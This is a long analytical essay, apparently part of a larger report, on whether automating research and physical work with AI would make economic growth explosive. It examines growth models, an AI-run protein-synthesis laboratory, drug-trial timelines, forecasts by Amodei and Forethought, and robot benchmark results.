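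Some branches of research pass the test easily on their own. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that implies a ratio λ/β of about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for software. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek have generalized the condition to a model in which hardware and software both improve. Algorithms and chip designs could therefore improve explosively while most of the economy did not. Trammell and Korinek are much less certain about how automating research alone would affect growth than about how automating production would. Research may also need information that only real-world activity generates, in which case a million virtual scientists would have to wait for the economy to supply it. Trammell and Korinek guess that automated research would matter most by bringing forward the date when machines can do everything else.

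### US productivity since 1950

Aghion, Jones and Jones also built a model in which output depends on many tasks, all of them essential. When machines take over some tasks, workers concentrate on the rest, so each remaining task gets more labour. If capital is plentiful and machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining tasks every year, output per worker grows at the constant rate x/(1 − σ), so automation can continue for a century without growth accelerating.

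To estimate x, Jones and Tonetti used an OpenAI research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge when machines had taken over each one. By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. With that value of x and an elasticity of 0.3, the formula gives 2.4 percent annual growth in the labour-augmenting part of productivity. The measured rate was 2.3 percent.

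Total factor productivity, the part of growth that more capital and labour cannot explain, rose 1.2 percent a year over the same period. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. They also estimate what would have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950 but machines had kept improving at their historical pace on the tasks they already did. At least 87 percent of the productivity growth would have disappeared, because better looms and calculators would have done little for an economy in which people still did everything else by hand.

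This is probably the best historical evidence for weak links, economists' term for essential tasks that hold back all the others. It suggests that further gains in coding, where AI is already strong, would add less to total output than the first competent robot electrician would.

The 87 percent figure is sensitive to the assumed elasticity. It falls to 57 percent at an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134 percent at 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have declined without further automation. TheVM result, which covers seventy years of economic history, also depends on a language model's estimates of when machines took over particular tasks. If those estimates overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the estimated advantage of machines over people in private business almost disappears, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. They plan to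 repeat the exercise many times to check its consistency.

They also run two simulations of the future in which research itself can be automated. In the first, AI continues the pattern of private business as a whole. Growth rises slowly to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth accelerates only after the vast majority of weak links have been automated.

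Historical data cannot show which of these futures to expect, because that depends on whether AI will resemble machines in general or computers in particular. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model leaves out most of what is new about AI. The model has a single stock of ideas that raises productivity on every task, whereas companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. It also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose numbers investors could increase. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building them.

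The two simulations also do not distinguish digital from physical work, so they cannot be used to estimate the delay between automating one and automating the other.

### A gap of 80 years, and what it depends on

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) does make the distinction. The economist Pascual Restrepo had assumed that machines could do any human task given enough computing power, at similar cost for all kinds of work. Bara drops the assumption of similar cost. Moravec's paradox is the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that perception and movement are easy for people but hard for computers, while the reverse is true of logic and mathematics.

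In the numerical example, an hour of human cognitive work takes 10^14 computer operations to replace and an hour of physical work takes 10^21. People supply 10^9 hours of work a year. The world's computers start with 10^22 operations a year, and this supply grows at a continuous rate of 0.2, or about 22 percent annually. Machines can take over a kind of work once the supply covers all the hours:

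- Cognitive work needs 10^14 × 10^9 = 10^23 operations, ten times the initial supply. Reaching that takes ln(10)/0.2 = 11.5 years.
- Physical work needs 10^21 × 10^9 = 10^30 operations, a hundred million times the initial supply. Reaching that takes ln(10^8)/0.2 = 92 years.

Subtract one from the other, and both the initial supply and the hours of work cancel out:

gap in years = ln(ratio of computing requirements) / (growth rate of computing)

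The ratio is ten million, and its natural logarithm is 16.1. Dividing that by a growth rate of 0.2 a year gives a gap of about 80 years. This result depends entirely on two assumed numbers. If computing power grew fourfold a year, a continuous rate of 1.39, the gap would be about 12 years.

Computing power has grown much faster than 22 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek report that the total capacity of Nvidia's AI chips doubled about every ten months over the six years to early 2026, or grew 2.3-fold a year. At that rate the gap is 19 years. They also cite estimates that the computing needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year. If robot control benefits from better software as much as reasoning does, the combined growth is about 4.6-fold a year and the gap is under 11 years. Fourfold is therefore a reasonable figure, but only if it includes software gains and if chip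 factories and power plants keep up for another decade.

The ratio is at least as doubtful. Bara cites 10^11 to 10^13 operations per second for language models doing reasoning tasks, and 10^15 to 10^18 for robots handling objects or finding their way around. Those ranges allow any ratio from a hundred to ten million, and the example uses the highest, ten million.

| Physical work needs this many times more computing | Computing grows 22% a year | Computing doubles every ten months | Computing grows fourfold a year |
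|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| 30,000 (middle of the range) | 52 years | 12 years | 7 years |
| 10 million (used in the example) | 81 years | 19 years | 12 years |

The upper end of the robot range includes detailed physics simulations. Engineers mostly use these to train a controller, which they can then copy to any number of robots. The human brain also poses a problem for the theory. By a common estimate, it performs about 10^15 operations per second, and that is enough for both mathematics and carpentry. A large gap in computing requirements may therefore reflect the poor quality of present robot software, which automated research might improve.

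The dates are less reliable than the gap between them, because they appear to contain a units error. Bara's introduction puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10^22 operations per second, which agrees with the figures in Trammell and Korinek. The example then uses 10^22 as the supply for a whole year, although a year has more than 30 million seconds. With that corrected and everything else unchanged, physical work would be within reach in about six years, and cognitive work would have been within reach some 75 years ago. The example also has an error in the other direction, since its 10^9 hours amount to only about half a million full-time workers. Computing power was plainly not the only thing missing. Automation also requires finding algorithms, gathering data and, for physical work, building robots, and the model includes none of these.

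The 80 years also don't measure a delay in growth. Because the example uses an elasticity of 1, output grows at half the rate of computing even while all physical work is still manual. That is about 10 percent a year in the original calibration. If computing grew fourfold a year, output would double every year without any robots. This is hard to believe if bottlenecks matter, and a lower elasticity would remove the result.

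### One task in twenty

Binder replies to all arguments of this kind that workers can move to the tasks not yet automated. If people must still do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. He expects that by then someone will probably have worked out how to automate the last tasks.

Even the model that economists use to argue for slow growth gives an increase at least as large as Binder's factor of 20 if displaced workers move to the tasks that remain. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if infinitely productive machines did 95 percent of tasks, output would rise by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), which is only 3.6 at their preferred elasticity of σ = 0.3. But this calculation keeps the same number of workers on each remaining task. Moving everyone else onto those tasks multiplies output by another 20, for a total of about 72. Under strict fixed proportions, where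 σ is zero, the first factor is 1 and the total is exactly Binder's 20.

The room for growth depends on what "one task in 20" means, and it has to mean a twentieth of the work people do now. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines already do 81 percent of all tasks, so a twentieth of all tasks would be about a quarter of those left for people. Freed workers could then increase the labour on those tasks less than fourfold. The number of workers matters more than the number of tasks. If the tasks not yet automated employ a fifth of the workforce, labour on them can grow at most fivefold.

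Displaced workers also have to be able to do the remaining tasks. Trammell and Korinek note that a skill can act as a fixed input, like land, if other workers cannot acquire it. An accountant could carry materials on a building site within days, especially with an AI giving instructions, but could not soon replace an experienced high-voltage electrician. If the last tasks are mostly like the electrician's, the 20-fold reserve becomes available only as fast as people can train.

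A 20-fold increase is 4.3 doublings, so at the yearly doubling that Binder derives for a fully automated economy, the reserve of workers would last a little over four years once growth reached full speed, plus the slower build-up before that. For the economy to keep doubling every year after that, machines would have to take over about 38 percent of the remaining tasks each year in the task model with an elasticity of 0.3. The historical rate is under 2 percent for US business as a whole and 3 to 4 percent for computers and software. Sustaining Binder's growth rate would therefore require automating the last and presumably hardest tasks roughly ten times as fast as the average in those two industries.

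Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, give a reason to expect the opposite. In their model, machines learn a task from the data the economy generates by doing it. The share of tasks left to people shrinks ever more slowly, and people keep some tasks for a long time because they still do them more cheaply, even where machines could do the work. But that result assumes a fixed stock of capital. When capital can accumulate, as it would on a huge scale in Binder's economy, growth in the model becomes explosive despite strong bottlenecks.

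Prices also support Binder's view. As everything else becomes plentiful, the remaining human tasks become extremely valuable. Trammell and Korinek show that rising wages eventually make even expensive robots worth building, provided that robots can do the work at some cost. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by the pseudonymous Bayesian Investor, goes further and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. On that view, the rate of automation and the arrival date of general-purpose robots are the important numbers.

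That seems right about the end state, but it skips the years in between, when the elasticity determines how much the tasks not yet automated limit output. Binder's reply defeats the claim that a few tasks that are hard to automate would prevent a large boom. An economy that produced 20 times as much, or even four times, and then stalled would still be transformed. But the reply does not show that growth would continue at the same pace afterwards.

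The reply also applies only when labour is the bottleneck. In the project described at the start, some of the 20 days of physical work may be spent waiting for cells to divide or concrete to harden, and twenty times as many workers would not speed up either.

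## Laboratories and clinical trials: how far physical research can be hurried

Physical research involves thinking, handling and waiting. A biologist decides what to test, someone mixes the liquids and moves the samples, and then they wait for the cells to grow. AI can speed up the thinking directly and robots can take over the handling, but the length of the wait depends largely on chemistry and biology.

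### Slow answers and partial answers

Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, argues that forecasters have paid too little attention to how much harder some sciences are than others. An actuator acts on the world and a sensor measures the result, so the bandwidth in the title is roughly how much an AI can try, and learn, in a given time. A compiler processes a large program and returns detailed error messages within milliseconds. Quinn contrasts this with an AI hiring a contractor to order a protein from a synthesis laboratory. Such an order usually takes days or weeks, and a drug trial takes years.

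Some AI experiments take longer than many biology experiments. Code can compile in milliseconds, but compiling shows only that a program is well formed. Testing whether a new training method produces a better AI model can take a three-month training run. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* puts a simple biology experiment, such as giving bacteria the gene for a fluorescent protein, at a few days of effort and less than $100. More interesting experiments take at least a week of labour.

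Results also differ in how much information they contain. A compiler identifies the line that failed, whereas a drug trial may run for three years and produce little more than a statistically uncertain yes or no. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds works, and that each test can rule out half of those remaining. Ten tests in a row will find it, because 2^10 is 1,024. If each test takes a year, the search takes ten years. Testing all 1,000 compounds at once takes one year but requires 1,000 tests. More money can therefore shorten the search, but not below the length of a single test.

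In mathematics, checking a candidate solution takes almost no computation, so a computer can generate and score huge numbers of them. Such methods have improved results on problems that had been open for decades. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts this with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

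OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a robotic laboratory in Boston, tried to automate both the thinking and the physical work in experiments. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe connecting the laboratory to GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, to try to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This method makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. The mixture contains many salts, sugars, amino acids and other ingredients that affect one another, so it is hard to improve by reasoning alone.

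GPT-5 designed plates of small reactions, robots mixed and incubated them, and software returned the measurements to GPT-5 for the next round. In six rounds over six months, the system tested 29,527 different mixtures. The best one produced a standard fluorescent protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698, which Olsen and colleagues published in 2025. It also yielded 27 percent more protein per litre. Only two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed had fundamental flaws.

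People did more of the work than the phrase "autonomous lab" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' protocols, and people prepared and loaded the reagents. When the results of identical reactions in the first round varied by more than 40 percent, people reformulated several ingredients to reduce the noise. They also bought some of the extra ingredients GPT-5 proposed. After the third round, they changed the DNA template and improved the bacterial extract.

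Performance jumped in the fourth round, when many mixtures beat the record for small plates. But GPT-5 had just gained access to the internet, data-analysis tools and Olsen's paper, and was also working with the improved DNA and extract. This experiment can't show how much of the jump came from GPT-5's own ideas. The comparison with the old record also relies on figures from another laboratory. The headline cost comes from follow-up tests in small tubes, at least some of which people ran by hand.

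OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system, and that laboratory work still needs experienced operators. When Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six reached levels visible in a standard gel test.

The six rounds took about 180 days. A reaction typically incubated for 20 hours, so incubation would have needed only five of those days if all the plates in each round had incubated at once. Running GPT-5 probably took little of the remaining time. Most of it presumably went on preparing materials, improving procedures and waiting for shared equipment, and some incubations ran to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy. The last three rounds took only two months. A larger and better-organised laboratory might have finished all six in a few weeks, even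 if the reactions ran no faster. The main constraint on this kind of experiment was therefore handling, which more and better robots could relieve.

Other laboratories are also trying to automate the full cycle of research, from hypothesis to experiment and back. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot originally built for drug discovery. According to Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), the system identified open questions about ordinary yeast, recommended experiments, evaluated the results and refined its knowledge. In materials research, robots now run battery experiments around the clock. In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) asks whether scientists can trust such machines to get the results right. The title suggests that graduate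 students still have to step in to fix problems.

It is hard to estimate from these demonstrations how much science as a whole could speed up. Zitnik, who is optimistic about the approach, writes that evidence for the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal. Teams also choose problems that suit their robots. Cell-free synthesis experiments produce a clear numerical result within a day or so, but few questions about human disease can be answered that quickly and clearly.

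### A drug's timeline when discovery takes no time

Drug development is an example of research in which waiting takes up most of the schedule. The table uses round numbers for a hypothetical but fairly typical drug.

| Stage | What takes the time | Years today | Years if discovery is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Finding a biological target and a compound that acts on it | 4 | 0 |
| Preclinical work | Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 | 1 |
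| Phase 1 | Testing safety and dose in a small group of people | 1 | 1 |
| Phase 2 | Looking for the first good evidence of benefit in patients | 2 | 2 |
| Phase 3 | Comparing the drug with a placebo or existing treatment in a large group | 3 | 3 |
| Review | Examining the evidence for approval | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **12** | **8** |

Instant discovery would cut the total by a third. If regulators also decided instantly, seven years would remain. A single failure could cancel the gain from faster discovery. Suppose the first compound fails at the end of Phase 2, four years after preclinical work began, and its designers need that result to find a better compound. The successful drug then arrives after twelve years, the same as without AI.

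Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, is near the end of this schedule. The company announced in September 2026 that it had given the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Finding a compound faster with AI does not shorten this stage.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a biologist by training, gives the best reason to think that AI could shorten trials as well. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argues that much of the slowness of trials comes from having to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of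 the drug's effect. A drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients, so recruitment can finish much sooner.

His example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks two months would have been enough, and that about one year from start to finish is a plausible delay for a highly effective drug. But those trials had an unusual advantage because many participants were soon exposed to the virus during the epidemic. Researchers testing a drug against a slow disease have to wait for the disease to progress, even if the drug works perfectly. Ageing is the extreme case, and Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that even a very capable AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow it.

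The table gives the delay for one drug, not the rate at which drugs arrive. With enough clinics and volunteers, a hundred instantly discovered drugs could start preclinical work in the same month and reach patients together eight years later, but patients would not benefit from the faster discovery before then. An estimate of how much AI speeds up research can therefore be correct about the rate and still mislead readers about when the results will arrive.

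### Fewer experiments, simulated experiments and parallel experiments

Better-chosen experiments reduce the number of tests needed. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research labour to designing the most useful ones. In a small example, GPT-5 proposed more than 20 extra ingredients, several of which ended up in the best mixtures. It also suggested some of the ingredients behind Olsen's savings before anyone gave it Olsen's paper.

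But predicting which experiments would succeed proved difficult. In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, criticised and scored GPT-5's designs. The best mixtures came from designs with low scores as well as high ones. A better judge might pick more accurately, but even a perfect one would still need at least one test to be run, and that test would take as long as before.

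Simulation can replace some tests. The standard example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods, at their current rate, would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. They add that it mainly predicts a protein's final shape, while experiments can also reveal other properties that matter for drugs. AlphaFold also learned from structures that people had measured over decades of laboratory work, and where comparable measurements don't exist, someone has to make them first.

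Simulation works much better in fields where the rules are fully known. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, which was possible because a simulated game of chess is a real game. According to Transformer, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that self-driving cars followed a similar path but took decades, because safety and practical concerns limited how quickly each version could learn. Nobody has a complete set of rules for a city street or a human liver, so a simulator of either can give wrong results with no sign of error, and researchers will find the errors only by comparing those results with the real thing.

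Running many experiments at once saves the most time when they don't depend on one another. It cannot shorten the longest single test, and it needs more equipment, materials and sometimes volunteers. Smith and colleagues report that reagents and other supplies, rather than staff, account for most of the cost of an autonomous laboratory.

Shrinking experiments so that hundreds fit on one plate can also change the result. The mixture with the lowest cost yielded 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the wells of a plate, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid. Another mixture yielded as much in tubes but 0.72 grams per litre in the wells. A researcher who used only plates could therefore have rejected the mixture that was cheapest in tubes.

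### Amodei's century of biology in five to ten years

Amodei predicts that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He counts those years from the arrival of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", not from when AI research is automated. He imagines these systems working as biologists, not just analysing data. They would design experiments, invent measurement methods, and either control laboratory robots or tell people what to do.

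Amodei bases the estimate on his view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He expects such discoveries to come at least ten times as often if there are many more talented researchers. He notes that a small number of people make most of them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel.

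This is a reasonable argument that biology has been short of good ideas, but it is weaker evidence for a factor of ten because it relies on successes seen in hindsight. In 1990, CRISPR would have been one of thousands of potentially useful curiosities, and people would have had to test many of the others to rule them out. Adding researchers has also had disappointing results. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the effective number of researchers worldwide rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while technological progress kept roughly the same pace. Amodei could reply that talent matters more than numbers.

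He doesn't expect biology to go a hundred times faster, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes a minimum amount of time that more thinking cannot remove. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. These views are consistent if the main limit is the time that successive experiments take. After a few rounds, running more experiments in parallel could produce a great deal, but before then even a vast research effort would produce little.

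The figure for drugs depends on trials taking about a year. A few attempts of that length fit within five to ten years. If each attempt took the eight years in the table, a second attempt that had to wait for the result of the first would miss the deadline. Amodei's forecast therefore requires either treatments effective enough for short trials to prove that they work, or animal, cell and computer models good enough to make most trials unnecessary. Tools for basic research don't need clinical trials, so his estimate is more plausible for them than for medicines.

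Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. One commenter on his essay on the forum GreaterWrong objects that he seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the smartest people for five to ten years, without explaining why progress would stop there. Far more capable systems might find ways around delays that look fixed today. Another commenter quotes his remark that the pace he describes is probably near the limit of what society could absorb, so his forecast may partly reflect what he thinks people would allow.

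### Forethought's century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse claim more broadly that AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, which they call a technology explosion. The decade begins soon after AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do, and they allow for a lag of a few years before technological progress speeds up.

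They start from the same kind of research model as Trammell and Korinek, in which technology A grows at a rate that depends on total research effort S:

(dA/dt)/A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here α is a constant, λ is 0.75 and β, which reflects how fast ideas get harder to find, is 2.4. Making progress ten times faster immediately takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times the research effort. Keeping up that pace as ideas get harder to find requires effort to grow 40 percent a year, or about 29-fold over the decade. Research effort must therefore grow about 620-fold in total. In the conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten million-fold, enough for more than 300 years of progress.

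This version treats research as pure thought. To include laboratories and manual work, they divide research effort into cognitive work C and physical inputs P:

S = C^0.7 · P^0.3

The weights come from American data that put labour at about 70 percent of research spending. If P stays fixed, C has to rise by a factor of 620^(1/0.7), or nearly 10,000. They use 10,000, which is far below ten million. On these assumptions, physical limits raise the amount of thinking required but don't come close to preventing the explosion.

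The result depends heavily on the formula's elasticity of substitution, which is 1. If it were 0.5, with the same weights and fixed physical inputs, unlimited thinking would raise research effort only 3.3-fold, and progress would be about 2.5 times faster. Reaching the tenfold pace would then require 6.5 times as many laboratories, and people or robots to run them, at the start of the decade and about 190 times as many by the end.

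MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a less favourable model in a footnote that they credit to Trammell. In this model, extra researchers first take on the work that people can do in parallel, so the remaining work increasingly consists of experiments that must be run in sequence. Ten million times the research effort then makes progress only about 13 times faster, even if ideas do not get harder to find. They concede that the case is no longer clear under this model.

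Their other defence is that overall progress is an average, so rapid gains in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could add up to a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics stood still. They expect drug development to speed up less than fields that rely on reasoning or simulation. The averaging argument may be right about technology as a whole, but it is much less help in predicting physical production, since a century of progress in mathematics would not by itself produce better steel or cheaper motors.

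But drug development is also a poor guide to industry. Engineers don't have to follow volunteers for years to learn whether a motor works, and they can test a new battery material on thousands of cells at once. Some tests are slow, such as checking whether a part will last 20 years, but manufacturers can often start selling before those tests finish. For most of the technology that robots and factories need, experiments probably take days to months.

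### One-shot invention or trial and error

The most extreme forecasts assume that a sufficiently intelligent system would hardly need experiments. Quinn recalls an older fear that swarms of self-replicating nanomachines might appear only seconds after the first general AI. For that to happen, the AI would have to design working nanotechnology at the first attempt, without first going through a stage where it needed a lot of trial and error to succeed.

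Trial and error can succeed without understanding. Feala points out in *The closed-loop manifesto* that evolution produced the ribosome and the immune system with no foresight. Frances Arnold won a Nobel Prize for directed evolution, in which chemists improve a protein by repeatedly making random changes and measuring the results. But these cases don't show that understanding could never replace the testing.

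MacAskill and Moorhouse give general relativity as a counterexample. Einstein developed it from a deep knowledge of mathematics and from thought experiments as much as physical ones, which is a good reason not to assume that every advance needs a lot of new data. But a theory of gravity has few components, whereas a new machine can fail because of an impurity, a vibration or a supplier's mistake that no theory would have predicted.

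GPT-5's first round of experiments was close to a one-shot test. It designed 7,502 mixtures from what it had learned in training, without any experimental results, and did not beat the record for small plates until the fourth round, when it had better tools and materials. The problem was modest compared with nanotechnology. Much stronger models now exist, so this result is weak evidence of what they could do at the first attempt, but there is still no example of an AI system inventing a complex physical technology without repeated tests.

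Commenters on Amodei's essay propose a compromise in which slow experiments limit AI only until it builds better tools for running them. One argues that if nanotechnology is physically possible, AI would develop it fairly quickly and could then experiment much faster. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion gave a 30 to 40 percent chance that nanotechnology and other radical technologies would arrive within five to ten years of powerful AI. The early work on nanotechnology would still have to use existing equipment, so it could go only as fast as today's laboratories allow.

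Human-like robots are the more immediate version of this idea. The commenter who made the argument about nanotechnology expects them to make experiments at least ten times faster than working through people. That gain is plausible in a laboratory like Ginkgo's, where chemistry needed perhaps five days out of six months. It isn't plausible in an eight-year drug programme, because patients would still need time to respond even if a robot prepared every dose and took every measurement.

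## Robots at work and people directed by AI

To take over the handling in any laboratory, and later in any factory, a robot would have to work in rooms and with objects that nobody had prepared for it. About five million robots work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026), but most of them repeat movements that an engineer programmed for one fixed place. Developers now hope to replace that programming with general-purpose models. The usual kind, a vision-language-action model, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's next movements.

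### Tests in unfamiliar places

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang et al., 2026) tested eight AI systems on real robots at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. Five were vision-language-action models and three were general AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7). At each site, an operator made up a task using whatever objects were there, then ran two systems in turn on the same robot without knowing which was which. None of the systems had practised the task.

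After 5,699 such comparisons in September and October 2026, no system had succeeded in more than 13 percent of its attempts at any of six kinds of task, such as stacking, opening and closing things, or handling cloth. Together, the systems succeeded in 30.7 percent of attempts at tasks that people rated from 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4 percent at tasks rated 9 or 10.

Robot arms did better with practice. In a separate test, the team gave the five robot models 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded on the same robot in the same place. The best model on each of three types of robot arm then succeeded in 82 to 94 percent of trials, averaged over five tasks. On a walking humanoid, no model completed any task. Even on the arms, one model opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker in its holder, and a model that did well on one type of robot often did poorly on another.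 A factory can therefore often get a robot arm to do one fixed job after 100 demonstrations, but a repair crew that meets a new problem every hour cannot record 100 demonstrations of each one.

The size of this study matters because, according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), published robot evaluations usually involve fewer than 15 trials. Even ten successes in 15 trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 42 to 85 percent.

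In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared robot models with people. They trained 30 models for 42 simulated tasks, and the best succeeded 8.8 percent of the time. Three expert operators, who controlled the simulated arms through virtual-reality equipment under the same time limits, succeeded 76 percent of the time. The operators had an advantage because each had more than 1,000 hours of practice and had helped record the training data. On 18 tasks with real robots, the best result among the models was 12.8 percent.

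Companies report better results. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, announced in September 2026 that its robots had completed 56 percent of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The scoring was strict. A robot had to collect every toy or fold the whole towel, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure (腾讯科技, *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*). But the robots did only three chores (tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels) and had learned all three elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. That probably explains much of the difference from Nguyen and colleagues' results, where the tasks were new as well.

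The robots were also slow. A person would need about a minute to fold four towels, but folding them took more than five minutes in one of Figure's videos, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

### Robots with paying customers

The research firm IDC estimates that manufacturers shipped close to 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 (quoted in Sellers, 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*). About 70 percent went to research laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data. That leaves roughly 7,500 for ordinary work.

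Digit, a humanoid robot made by Agility Robotics, has one of the better-documented work records, because the company had to publish its accounts before a planned stock-market listing. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reports more than 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites, about as many hours as 32 people work in a year. In 2025, the company had $1.8 million in sales and an operating loss of $140 million.

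Much of Digit's work is moving plastic storage boxes. At one customer's sites it moved about 25,000 of them with roughly 98 percent "operational accuracy", according to the company. If that means one box in 50 went wrong, a robot moving a box a minute would need help about once an hour. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in 11 months, or about 400 per working day. Sellers points out that each of these deployments covers one task in one controlled area. People are also still faster at factory work, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

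### Where the training data come from

Robot developers have to make their own data because there is no ready-made record of things like how hard to grip a cup. They have three main ways to do it.

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot, for example by moving a second arm that the robot copies, while software records the camera images and the movements. A model then learns to predict the movements from the images. The data fit the robot exactly, but an hour of data takes at least an hour of someone's time, and the objects have to be put back by hand after every attempt.

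Video of people is much cheaper than data from robots. Figure reports that in its *Project Go-Big*, a humanoid learned to navigate cluttered homes from human video alone. Handling objects is harder to learn this way, because video does not record force and robot grippers differ from human hands. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops robot models, found that its models could transfer skills from people to robots only once their training included enough varied robot data. Human video therefore supplements robot data but doesn't yet replace it.

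A simulated robot can fall over millions of times without damage. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a whole-body controller, trained on 1,000 hours of human motion and by trial and error in simulation, that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Simulation suits balance and walking because engineers can calculate how rigid bodies move. A crumpled towel or a sticky drawer is much harder to simulate accurately.

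More data clearly help. Figure trained two models of the same design on the same examples of the three chores, but first trained one of them on a large collection of recorded human behaviour. That model succeeded in 56 percent of the home trials, compared with 9 percent for the other. The company also says that success rises predictably with the amount of such data, as it does for language models. According to 腾讯科技, the collection grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, as much as 2,100 people would produce by recording day and night. At that pace, recordings of people may soon no longer be scarce.

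Nobody knows whether the same curve leads to reliable robots. If every tenfold increase in data halved the number of failures, getting from 44 percent failures to 1 percent would take between five and six tenfold increases, or roughly 300,000 times as much data. Automated AI research could help robotics most by finding a better learning method, which could make most of that data unnecessary. Davidson argues in Transformer that such methods must be possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, replies that an automated researcher would probably be worst at finding new paradigms.

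### From remote work to physical work

Binder expects the problem to need no separate solution once AI can do every remote job, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require the skills needed to run a robot, including learning on the job.

Much depends on whether "every" remote job includes jobs like steering an underwater vehicle from a control room. If it does, the conclusion follows almost by definition, but AI would have to be able to control machines before anyone could say it had automated remote work. If it doesn't, the argument depends on whether skill at office work carries over to controlling robots.

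Nguyen and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. On the same tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra made more progress than the specialised robot models, by 12 and 11 percentage points on average, although Grok 4.7 fell 7.5 points behind. This is striking because OpenAI and Anthropic sell these models mainly for work on computers. But the specialised models performed poorly, and the general ones still failed at least 87 percent of the time in every kind of task. Models of this generation can prove new theorems, so their difficulty with physical tasks is a fairly clear example of Moravec's paradox.

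Binder acknowledges that today's systems are far from doing every remote job, so their failures don't refute his argument. But AI research is only a small part of remote work, and it could become largely automatic while AI was still bad at controlling robots. In that case, Binder's argument would not apply until some time after AI research had begun to accelerate.

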